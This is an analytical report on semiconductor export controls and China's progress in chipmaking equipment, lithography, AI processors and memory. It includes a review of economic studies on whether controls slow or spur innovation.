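The Affiliates Rule also shows that a government gains little by acting quickly if it does not keep the rule in force. Washington suspended it after six weeks, before the temporary licence for some sales to subsidiaries had even expired. Listed companies have since had more than a year to reduce their stakes below 50 percent, whereas the carmakers' losses were immediate. In return for the suspension, Washington got a pause in China's rare-earth restrictions. The pause also helped manufacturers in allied countries, but those countries had no say in the exchange.

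Of Tan's examples, the most damaging to trust is the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Making the chip requires ASML's EUV machines. The Netherlands had given up selling those machines to China at Washington's request, but American companies could now earn money there from chips made with them.

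## What China has built under the controls

Chinese equipment makers supplied more than a quarter of the chipmaking equipment sold in China in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2021, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein reported by the Hindustan Times. They have advanced furthest in etching, deposition and cleaning. Chinese chip plants still depend on foreign machines, mostly from ASML, for the more demanding lithography steps, but they have used those machines to make AI processors and memory chips of the kind the United States wanted to keep them from producing.

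### State funding before and after 2022

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign suppliers long before the US rules of October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, known as the Big Fund. A year later it made chips a priority of Made in China 2025, its plan for upgrading manufacturing. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the public money spent on this effort at about $150 billion. Made in China 2025 aimed for domestic companies to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, and chips they made entirely with American and Dutch machines would have counted towards that target.

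In 2024 the Big Fund opened a third phase with 344 billion yuan ($49 billion). Some state money goes directly to chipmakers as grants. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, added up the grants in SMIC's annual reports and found that they came to $2.72 billion from 2018 to 2025, or 49 percent of the company's operating profit, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*. Without them, SMIC would have made an operating loss in four of those years. State funds also buy stakes in SMIC's new plants, but Tung did not count these investments as subsidies.

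This money helped chipmakers expand but did not require them to buy Chinese machines. A former employee of the toolmaker Naura told Reuters that SMIC preferred American equipment and hardly gave Chinese suppliers a chance until export restrictions left it no choice.

### The domestic-equipment requirement

Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) describes a government rule that creates customers for Chinese toolmakers. Chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published the rule, which Reuters learned of from three anonymous sources. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make allowances when domestic tools are scarce and ask for less on advanced production lines. One source said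 officials would prefer much more than half and were eventually aiming for 100 percent.

The requirement also affects foreign machines that no government has restricted. A Chinese plant making simple chips may be allowed to buy a Japanese cleaning tool, but it could lose its building permit if it does.

Reuters does not say whether officials count machines or money, which makes a large difference because lithography is so expensive. It accounted for nearly 25 percent of world spending on chipmaking equipment in one year, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. A plant that spent $250 million of a $1 billion equipment budget on foreign lithography machines would have to spend two-thirds of the remaining $750 million on Chinese tools to bring their share of the budget to half. If officials count machines instead, the plant could reach half by buying many cheap Chinese ones.

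### How large the Chinese share is

Jiwei, a Chinese firm that analyses the chip industry, has published two other figures. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, explains how they differ.

| Source and year | Chinese share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2021 | Under 10% | Sales of chipmaking tools in China |
| Bernstein, 2026 | Over 25% | Sales of chipmaking tools in China |
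| Jiwei, 2025 | About 23% | Money that Chinese companies spent on new equipment that year |
| Jiwei, 2025 | 35% | Machines installed in Chinese plants |

The two estimates by value are consistent, since a 23 percent share in 2025 could easily have grown to more than 25 percent a year later. But they may not cover exactly the same buyers. Jiwei counts purchases by Chinese companies, while the other estimate, which covers sales in China, could also include sales to plants owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

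Chinese machines make up a larger share of purchases by number than by spending because they cost less on average. If plants buy 35 Chinese machines at $3 million each and 65 foreign ones at $5.4 million each, the Chinese machines account for 35 percent of the machines but only 23 percent of the spending. Part of the price difference arises because the most expensive tools, such as lithography machines, are mostly foreign.

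It is less clear which machines the 35 percent covers. Jiwei more plausibly counted the machines that plants installed during 2025, although 이 describes them as the machines already in the plants. The figure was only 25 percent a year earlier, and the Chinese share of all machines in use could hardly have risen so quickly. If Chinese plants had 1,000 machines, 250 of them Chinese, and half of the new machines they bought were Chinese, they would have had to add 667 machines in a single year to reach 35 percent. The wording of Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, also allows the figure to mean machines installed during 2025.

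South Korea's equivalent share has stayed at around 20 percent, so by this measure China now relies more on its own toolmakers than South Korea, one of the world's leading chip producers, does. But the share is an average across all tools, which makes it a poor guide to whether a plant could run without foreign suppliers. A plant that bought a hundred Chinese cleaning tools would raise the share considerably, but it would still have to stop production if it lost its foreign lithography machines.

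### Which tools Chinese companies can supply

The next table covers the steps other than lithography. It draws on Reuters, Nikkei Asia and Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools*.

| Step | Chinese supply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Naura's tools in use for 14 nm chips and in tests for 7 nm; AMEC says its tools can make 5 nm-class chips | Anonymous sources; company's own claim |
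| Cleaning and resist removal | About half of China's needs | Analysts' estimate |
| Deposition, polishing and resist coating | A wide choice, mainly for chips of 28 nm and above | Trade press |
| Measurement | Domestic tools replacing some foreign ones; no figure for their share | Interviews with executives |

China has made its clearest progress in etching. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron used to supply most of the advanced etching tools in China, and tools from Naura and AMEC have now replaced some of theirs. Naura also supplies etching tools for memory chips with more than 300 layers. Its tests on SMIC's 7 nm line were at an early stage in December 2025, so they do not show that SMIC could make 7 nm chips without foreign etching tools.

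Naura has also helped keep foreign machines running. When Lam Research could no longer service some of its equipment in China, Naura developed replacements for worn electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. Making a part is easier than building the whole machine, and it gives Naura experience with a competitor's design.

According to 이, Chinese companies have started with the tools that are easiest to develop. China's lack of EUV machines also increases demand for these tools, because the alternative, multi-patterning, takes more rounds of deposition and etching. Sales at most of the eight main Chinese toolmakers grew by between 14 and 69 percent in the first half of 2026. Naura is now among the world's ten largest equipment suppliers by revenue, according to Tom's Hardware.

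China's progress in measurement tools is harder to assess because estimates like those for cleaning tools are lacking. Executives told Nikkei Asia that domestic alternatives were replacing foreign ones here too. A plant with poor measurement tools finds its mistakes later, so it takes longer to raise its yield on every other machine.

Chinese companies are also weak in some materials. They supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for immersion lithography, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. A Chinese plant with a Chinese lithography machine would therefore still need foreign resist, and Japanese companies dominate the resist market. South Korean chipmakers found resist much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride.

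### From a first machine to regular production

Announcements about Chinese lithography often describe very different stages of development. A machine that produces the right light may be many years away from making chips customers would buy.

| Stage | What has to work | Chinese machines at this stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Light source, mirrors or lenses, and moving parts work together | EUV machine |
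| Tests in a chip plant | The machine prints patterns accurately and quickly enough, and seldom breaks down | Immersion machines |
| Regular production | Customers' chips reach an acceptable yield for months on end | Dry machines, according to their maker |

To test a new lithography machine, a chipmaker can print the same pattern on it and on a machine it already trusts, then compare the results. Each layer has to line up with the layers below it. Engineers may need to adjust the resist and the etching to suit the new machine, and some faults appear only after months of use. A chipmaker that moves real orders to the machine too early risks ruining wafers that have already had weeks of processing.

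Speed and reliability also determine how many machines a plant needs. Suppose an established machine processes 250 wafers an hour and is available 95 percent of the time, while a new one processes 100 and is available 60 percent of the time. The established machine averages about 237 wafers an hour and the new one 60, so the plant needs four new machines to match one established machine.

Moving from a working EUV prototype to commercial chip production can take many years. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and installed machines at research centres from 2006, but chipmakers began commercial production with EUV only in 2018 and 2019, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

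### SMEE's dry machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, presented a model of its next dry lithography machine at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2026. The company said that several machines had been working reliably on the production lines of leading Chinese logic and memory chipmakers, which it did not name. It claimed that the machines had processed more than 10 million wafers in total and were operational more than 92 percent of the time, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

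A machine that handles 100 wafers an hour and runs 92 percent of the time processes about 800,000 a year, so six machines could have processed the 10 million wafers in about two years. If SMEE counts a wafer again each time it returns for another layer, the number of finished wafers is much smaller.

SMEE also says that Chinese companies make more than 90 percent of the key components in these machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But a machine still depends on foreign suppliers if one of the remaining parts is a lens or a laser that nobody in China can make.

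Outside experts are more sceptical. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said that SMEE's best machine in series production was for 90 nm chips. It was rumoured to work so badly that Chinese chipmakers kept buying from ASML. The expert added that SMEE had been promising a 28 nm machine "in half a year" for about ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in October 2026 that he had not yet heard of mass production with the argon fluoride machine China announced a few years earlier (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

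These comments came before SMEE's claim and do not necessarily contradict it. Dry machines also include simpler models that use wavelengths longer than the 193 nm of argon fluoride, and SMEE may have sold mainly those. Such machines are still useful in an advanced plant, because every chip has some layers with coarse patterns. If a Chinese dry machine prints these layers, the plant can keep its immersion machines for the finer ones.

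### The domestic immersion machine

On 27 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and about twenty in 2027. A day later Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a report that relied on one anonymous source. The Straits Times carried the Reuters report as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*.

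Aishengna has existed since August 2023, with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders. It has no website and has published nothing about its work. According to Reuters' source, it took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Chinese executives had acknowledged that too many separate groups were working on lithography, a weakness the merger addresses.

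Yuliangsheng had already built an immersion machine, and SMIC has been testing one since September 2025, according to Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. The new machines use mostly Chinese parts. But HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* notes that some critical components come from abroad, chiefly Japan, and that the machines trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality. The Japanese government could still disrupt their production by restricting those components.

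Reports differ on how close the machines are to production use. Reuters' source said they needed further testing, and The Information expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT later in 2026. Two days after the Reuters report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that tests in chip plants had begun. If so, the company had met its target for the whole year by July. None of these reports says the machines were making chips for sale, and no chipmaker has confirmed using one in production. "Mass production" here means that Aishengna is building several machines of the same design.

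Aishengna plans to build 25 machines by the end of 2027, which is few compared with ASML's output or the number China already has. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Sterling in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. By one estimate, Chinese plants already had at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, partly because they had stockpiled them. Aishengna's machines would add about 7 percent to that total, and less to output if they are slower than the existing ones.

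A chipmaker with a free choice would not normally accept lower productivity and a higher cost per chip, but Sterling points out that a Chinese chipmaker might accept both if it expects to lose access to foreign machines or servicing. Besides bringing in revenue, early customers can also help Aishengna improve its machines by using them, as ASML's customers did during the two decades it spent improving its DUV machines.

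### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine, completed in early 2025, fills nearly a whole factory floor. It produces EUV light but had not made any working chips by the time of the report. The project is part of a six-year national programme, and Huawei coordinates the participating companies and state research institutes. Jacobs summarises the report in detail in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

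One source told Reuters that China's project to build an EUV lithography machine would have been almost impossible without the knowledge of former ASML engineers. The Chinese government began an aggressive campaign to recruit chip specialists abroad in 2019, offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). Some recruits worked in Shenzhen under false names. One of them, an ASML veteran, recognised former colleagues there who were also using aliases.

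The recruits included Lin Nan, who had been ASML's head of light-source technology. His team at a Shanghai research institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An experienced engineer knows which designs ASML tried and abandoned, and nobody can learn that by taking a finished machine apart. heise online notes that the confidentiality clauses in ASML's contracts are difficult to enforce in China.

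The project also needed parts that Chinese suppliers could not make. Its engineers bought components of older ASML machines second-hand and salvaged others from used ASML, Nikon and Canon equipment, some of it sold at online auctions. About 100 young engineers take components apart and rebuild them while cameras record each step, and those who reproduce a part can earn a bonus. Soviet engineers also copied Western technology, but the Shenzhen team includes people who worked on the technology it is copying. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype, but building twenty machines a year requires suppliers who can make every part repeatedly to the same standard.

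The mirrors are the main obstacle. Zeiss takes months to make and align the ones in ASML's machines. In early 2025, an optics institute in Changchun directed EUV light through a working optical system, but one source said it was still well behind Zeiss in accuracy.

The light source also has to become much stronger. In autumn 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex (also transliterated as Landau Flint) exhibited one in Shanghai that it said was 90 percent Chinese. Its output is just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). If light were the only limit, a machine that could process 160 wafers an hour with a 300-watt source would process eight with a 15-watt source. The company claims more than 100 hours of continuous operation and expects series production to take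 another three to five years. SMIC's investment arm is among its backers.

Forecasts for a complete Chinese EUV machine vary partly because they refer to different achievements. The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn says a one-off demonstration is possible, but he thinks China is unlikely to develop a machine for high-volume production within a decade. Such a machine also needs suitable masks and resists, and its mirrors must be kept free of stray particles.

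ASML took about 17 years to get from its prototype to commercial production. At the same pace, the Chinese project would get there in 2042, and if it took half as long, in 2033 or 2034. It could move faster than ASML did because its engineers know which approach works. But ASML could draw on Zeiss, Cymer and the rest of a supplier network that now includes more than 5,000 subcontractors, most of which cannot or will not supply a Chinese competitor.

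Chinese companies and officials have reasons to exaggerate. Ahn suspects that some announcements aim to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, adds that state-funded researchers must show results and attract new money. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution for similar reasons. The Shenzhen prototype is more credible than most such claims because the project was secret and the information came from people involved in it rather than from a company presenting a product. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He said that Chinese chipmakers were still using DUV.

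### SMIC's AI processors

SMIC makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 with DUV machines and multi-patterning. CSIS attributes SMIC's earlier 7 nm chips to ASML machines the company stockpiled before the controls, not to a Chinese breakthrough in lithography.

Industry insiders estimate this method's yield at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to the Hindustan Times. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large processors and costs $16,000 to process. The last column adds the assumption that the extra exposures make each wafer 50 percent more expensive.

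| | 80% yield | 40% yield | 40% yield and dearer wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips per wafer | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Wafers needed for 1 million working chips | 20,833 | 41,667 | 41,667 |
| Cost per wafer | $16,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost per working chip | $333 | $667 | $1,000 |

Halving the yield doubles the number of wafers needed to make the same number of working chips, which also ties up SMIC's scarcest machines. ASML estimates that DUV takes 34 lithography steps and EUV takes nine. At half the yield, DUV therefore needs about seven and a half times as many steps for each working chip. The limit on quantity is more serious than the cost, because the Chinese government can subsidise a chip that costs three times as much, but subsidies do not give SMIC more immersion machines.

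SMIC may also have reached the limit of how small it can print features. David Dai of Bernstein said of China's chipmakers that "they are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. The Korea Herald reports Chinese claims of capabilities close to 3 nm, but says most of the country's advanced production remains at around 7 nm. Huawei is instead trying to improve its chips with "Logic Folding", a technique that shortens the paths signals take through a chip. The company says it already uses this in a smartphone processor released in October 2026. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, a target outsiders cannot yet check.

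Despite these handicaps, China now produces a significant number of AI processors. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia shipped 678,000 in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was 34 percent, which implies a total of about 2 million processors and a share of nearly 29 percent for Huawei. These figures count processors and do not measure how much computing capacity each company supplied.

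Such chips are a small part of SMIC's business, and Tung finds that the great majority of its output is at 28 nm and above. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with its plants running at 97.3 percent of capacity. But its gross margin was about 30 percent, less than half of TSMC's. SMIC has grown quickly, but the world market for contract chipmaking has grown just as fast, so SMIC's share has stayed between 5 and 6 percent since 2022.

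### CXMT's memory chips

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in Hefei in 2016, has gained more market share than SMIC. It makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and had at most 2 percent of the world market in 2021. *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts CXMT's share of DRAM revenue at 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron sell more.

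CXMT has three plants, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month, and is building more, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT's capacity to reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15 percent of the world total. In the first nine months of 2026 CXMT earned 132 billion yuan, after losing 5.3 billion in the same period of 2025. Much of the profit came from a worldwide memory shortage that drove up prices, so it is a poor measure of technical progress. High prices also let CXMT pay for the extra steps of multi-patterning more easily than it could in a normal market.

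The size of CXMT's circuits is better evidence. TechInsights measured a half-pitch of 14.8 nm in the company's fourth-generation chips, well below the 18 nm at which the US rules of October 2022 classed DRAM as advanced. CXMT says that its fifth generation, now in mass production, reaches 11.95 nm with quadruple patterning. TechInsights has not yet checked this figure, but it is physically plausible. Quadruple patterning divides the printed half-pitch by four, so CXMT would need to print about 48 nm in one exposure, and an immersion machine can print 36 nm.

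YMTC, the main Chinese maker of storage memory (NAND), ranked third in the world by shipments in the second quarter of 2026. Storage chips suit Chinese toolmakers better than processors do because manufacturers increase a chip's storage capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which depends more on deposition and etching than on finer lithography.

Chinese companies still cannot produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM chips that AI processors need, in volume. The United States does not allow Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron to sell it to China. CXMT has begun trial production of HBM3E, and the Chinese chip designers Cambricon and T-Head are testing it. They could start using it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

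In October 2026, Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield for stacked memory at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). Small differences in the reliability of each layer can greatly change the yield of a stack. If each of eight chips has a 95 percent chance of working after assembly and one failure ruins the stack, 66 percent of stacks work. If the chance is 85 percent, only 27 percent do. CXMT might therefore need to improve each layer's success rate by only about ten percentage points to come close to SK Hynix's yield.

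CXMT nevertheless planned to begin limited production within two months. Its customers have few alternatives, and the HBM shortage had contributed to price increases of 20 to 50 percent for Chinese AI processors in September. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. Samsung was already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

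## Do controls slow or speed up domestic technology?

Chinese toolmakers have taken a larger share of their home market since 2022, but the controls are not the only possible reason, because the Chinese government had been funding the chip industry since 2014. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chipmaking equipment with the machines that make silicon solar cells. The United States never restricted those machines, yet Chinese companies now dominate the production of both the machines and the cells. CSIS argues that chipmaking equipment has been harder for them mainly because it is far more complex. The comparison shows that China can come to dominate an equipment industry without first being denied foreign machines, but it doesn't show how quickly Chinese chip tools would have improved without the controls.

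### What a control takes away and what it creates

An excluded chipmaker loses access to machines, spare parts and advice from the supplier's engineers. In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) point out that Chinese firms generally use imported technology to complement their own research rather than replace it. A ban can therefore stall research projects that depend on a foreign tool. It also raises costs and reduces the profits that pay for research.

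An export ban gives domestic toolmakers customers they could not win before, such as SMIC in China. Once a plant uses a domestic tool every day, its engineers find faults that the maker could not have found in its laboratory. Governments often add subsidies.

Controls can set chipmakers back soon after a ban, while the benefit to domestic toolmakers builds over years. Suppose a ban forces a plant to replace a foreign etching tool that gives a yield of 80 percent with a domestic one that gives 50 percent. With the plant's help, the toolmaker raises the yield by five percentage points a year. After three years the plant is at 65 percent, still below where it started, but the toolmaker is well ahead of where it would have been without the ban, when it had no orders. The plant needs six years to get back to 80 percent, and by then foreign tools will have improved. The loss lasts much longer for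 a lithography machine that takes fifteen years to develop. A study of chipmakers soon after a ban and a study of toolmakers ten years later could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions.

A ban may also have little effect. Hayakawa and Yang note that firms can stockpile, buy through intermediaries or replace lost profits with subsidies. Others learn to use less of the restricted goods. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after 2022 Chinese AI research moved towards methods that use less computing power, though they do not claim to prove that the controls caused the shift.

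### Difference-in-differences

Comparing a company's research spending before and after a control is misleading if the spending was already growing. Huawei is often cited as a company that innovated more under pressure. According to Hayakawa and Yang, its research spending rose 23 percent, from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, when the United States put it on the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022. But it had risen 70 percent in the three years to 2018.

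Economists try to measure the effect of controls with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that lost access to a product with the change at similar firms that kept it.

| Average research spending | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that lost access | $10 million | $16 million | +$6 million |
| Firms that kept access | $8 million | $12 million | +$4 million |
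| Estimated effect of the control | | | +$2 million |

The calculation assumes that without the control, spending would have grown by the same amount in both groups. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether spending grew in parallel before the control. Even if it did, something else may have affected one group when the control began. If the government gave each excluded firm a $2 million research grant at that time, the grant would explain the whole effect.

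### Three studies of Chinese firms

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. The Commerce Department initially proposed restricting 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review, so the study could compare firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Hayakawa and Yang studied Chinese firms on the Entity List. So did *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), from the American research organisation MITRE.

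| | Liu and colleagues | Hayakawa and Yang | Albertson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded firms | Importers of goods restricted in 2007 | Publicly traded firms on the Entity List | 149 firms on the Entity List, some privately owned |
| Period | 2000–2013 | 2015–2022 | 2012–2024 |
| Research spending | +49% | No significant change | Not measured |
| Patent applications | +41% | Not measured | Not measured |
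| Revenue | −3% | No significant change | −58% |
| Assets | −6% (capital only) | −6% | −36% |

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that exclusion encourages research. The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from all foreign suppliers fell by 55 percent, so they did not fully replace the American goods from elsewhere. Their patent applications rose both in the restricted technologies and in unrelated fields. When the researchers matched each firm with a very similar one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant and could have been due to chance. Matching may also not correct for how US officials chose which goods to drop. They did so partly by military importance, so the Chinese government may have had more reason to support work on the restricted goods anyway.

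The study also covers Chinese companies that supplied the restricted goods, the group most like today's toolmakers. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The reported increase of 0.07 applications per firm each year implies a rise from about one application a year for every fifty suppliers to one for every eleven. The researchers also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. A company that learned to make a restricted product in 2010 would count as a supplier from the beginning, which makes the growth in patents look more typical of suppliers than it was.

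Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending among firms on the Entity List. They followed firms for only about a year after their addition to the list, which is too short for many research programmes to change. Their sample also leaves out Huawei, which is not publicly traded.

Albertson and colleagues found much larger losses. Revenue was 35 percent lower in the first year and 82 percent lower after five years, although the second figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. The firms shrank, but their solvency did not change significantly.

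Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data for this study, which required at least three years of figures after listing. Firms that closed soon after listing are therefore missing, which makes the controls look less harmful than they were. The data also do not show whether listed firms moved business to new subsidiaries, as the US government says they do. If they did, some of the lost revenue went to another company in the same group, and the controls look more harmful than they were.

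The two Entity List studies also differ on productivity. Hayakawa and Yang found that income per employee rose after listing, while Albertson and colleagues found that revenue per worker fell, since revenue dropped faster than employment. Albertson and colleagues covered a longer period, so the decline is more convincing as a lasting effect. But revenue per worker is a crude measure of technology, because a firm that has lost its customers sells less per worker even if its engineers are making progress.

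Differences in the severity of the restrictions may explain much of the disagreement about research. The firms affected in 2007 lost some of their inputs but only about 3 percent of their sales, so most could still pay for research. A firm on the Entity List faces much wider restrictions, so it may have a stronger reason to develop domestic alternatives but less money to do so.

### Why patents and subsidies can mislead

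A firm can apply for a patent without showing that its invention works in a factory. Many firms also file patents to block competitors or gain bargaining power. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that this strategic patenting was especially common among Chinese makers of computers and telecommunications equipment between 2007 and 2011. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the 2007 rule over a period that includes those years, and electrical machinery was one of the two largest groups of restricted goods. Some of the extra patents may therefore reflect the patent boom. Liu and colleagues found that granted patents rose too, which makes it less likely that the firms were just copying foreign inventions, but a granted patent can still have little practical value. Patents can also understate progress, because companies often keep manufacturing methods secret.

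Research intensity, the ratio of research spending to a firm's assets or sales, has a different problem because it can rise without any increase in research. If a firm with $100 million of assets spends $5 million on research, its intensity is 5 percent. If its assets fall to $94 million and it spends the same amount, its intensity rises to 5.3 percent. Hayakawa and Yang think this explains why several earlier studies found that listed firms had become more innovative.

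Government money makes research spending and patents harder to interpret. Hayakawa and Yang found that state subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 percent, mainly for firms facing a presumption of denial. If the government paid because of the controls, the resulting research is partly an effect of the controls, but it came at a cost because the money could have supported something else. Albertson and colleagues mention studies of Russia in which aid to sanctioned firms left other firms with less credit. When unlisted firms lose credit in this way, comparing listed firms with them overstates the listed firms' success.

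Comparisons of Chinese toolmakers before and after October 2022 have the same problem. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* dates the third phase of China's state chip fund to May 2024, so a researcher who simply compared 2022 with 2026 would mistake the effects of that phase for effects of the export controls.

### When a strict control backfires

A strict control can deny a country fewer machines in the long run than a milder one. In a hypothetical model, plants in the excluded country want to buy $2 billion of a certain tool each year. They prefer the foreign version, so a domestic company can sell only as much as the control blocks. Developing an alternative would take the company five years and cost $2 billion. It keeps a fifth of its sales as profit, and it invests only if the profit from ten years of sales would repay the cost. All foreign suppliers obey the control, and once the domestic tool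 is ready, it replaces everything they may not sell.

If the control blocks 40 percent of sales, the domestic company can expect $1.6 billion in profit over ten years, so it does not invest and the shortage continues. If the control blocks all sales, the company can expect $4 billion over the same period, so it develops the tool and ends the shortage.

| Control | Tools denied in the first 5 years | Tools denied in 20 years |
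|---|---|---|
| 40% of sales blocked, no domestic alternative | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| All sales blocked, alternative ready after 5 years | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| All sales blocked, alternative ready after 12 years | $10 billion | $24 billion |

Over twenty years, the strict control backfires if the domestic company can develop a substitute in less than eight years, and denies more than the looser control if development takes longer. This is one reason to treat EUV machines differently from cleaning tools. A government that mainly wants to delay a rival for the next five years would choose the strict control however long the substitute takes.

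Subsidies can also reverse the result. With a grant of just over $400 million, the domestic company would invest even under the milder control. The milder control would then deny only $4 billion of tools before the alternative was ready, while the strict one would still deny $10 billion. China resembles this version of the model because its state support began long before 2022 and would probably have continued under looser controls. However, if the government pays more because the controls are strict, as the subsidies to listed firms suggest, the case for milder controls strengthens again. In a market as small as Russia's, even a complete ban may not create enough sales to justify the investment.

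The model leaves out what the controls cost the supplier countries and what the denied chips would have been used for. Models that include such effects can favour strict controls. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical study in which restrictions benefit the dominant country even though they hurt some of its firms. It also cites a model with technology transfer in which comprehensive semiconductor restrictions could benefit the country imposing them.

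### What American suppliers lost

The lead that controls protect also depends on how fast the suppliers advance. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues examined American companies whose Chinese customers had been added to a US export-control list. They compared them with similar-sized companies in the same industry that also sold to China.

The affected suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than expected, which reduced their combined market value by $130 billion. This figure reflects investors' estimate of all future losses, not lost sales. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment declined relative to the comparison group. They also stopped selling to some Chinese customers who were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods. They did not find enough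 new customers elsewhere. The Chinese firms, meanwhile, formed relationships with new Chinese suppliers. This supports the view that controls can hurt a chipmaker while helping the domestic companies that sell to it.

The study covers many industries, not just chips, and its company accounts end in 2022. It shows that controls reduced the money available for research, but it found no significant fall in capital spending. Its main results do not include research spending, so it does not show that companies did less research.

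Andreas Schumacher's CSIS paper *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares research spending at the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in the two years before and after each set of controls. He used the companies' calls with investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. After the Huawei listing of 2019, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. After the October 2022 rules, it rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and 27 percent at the others.

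The 2022 controls are very unlikely to have raised research spending by the 41 percentage points that a simple difference-in-differences calculation gives, and Schumacher does not claim that they did. He suggests that the affected companies were the ones selling to the fast-growing market for AI chips, so they and the comparison group would have grown at different rates anyway. The study rules out a collapse in research but cannot show how much the affected companies would have spent if they had also kept their Chinese sales. Schumacher also chose the companies from the index as it stood in September 2024, which favours those that had done well by then.

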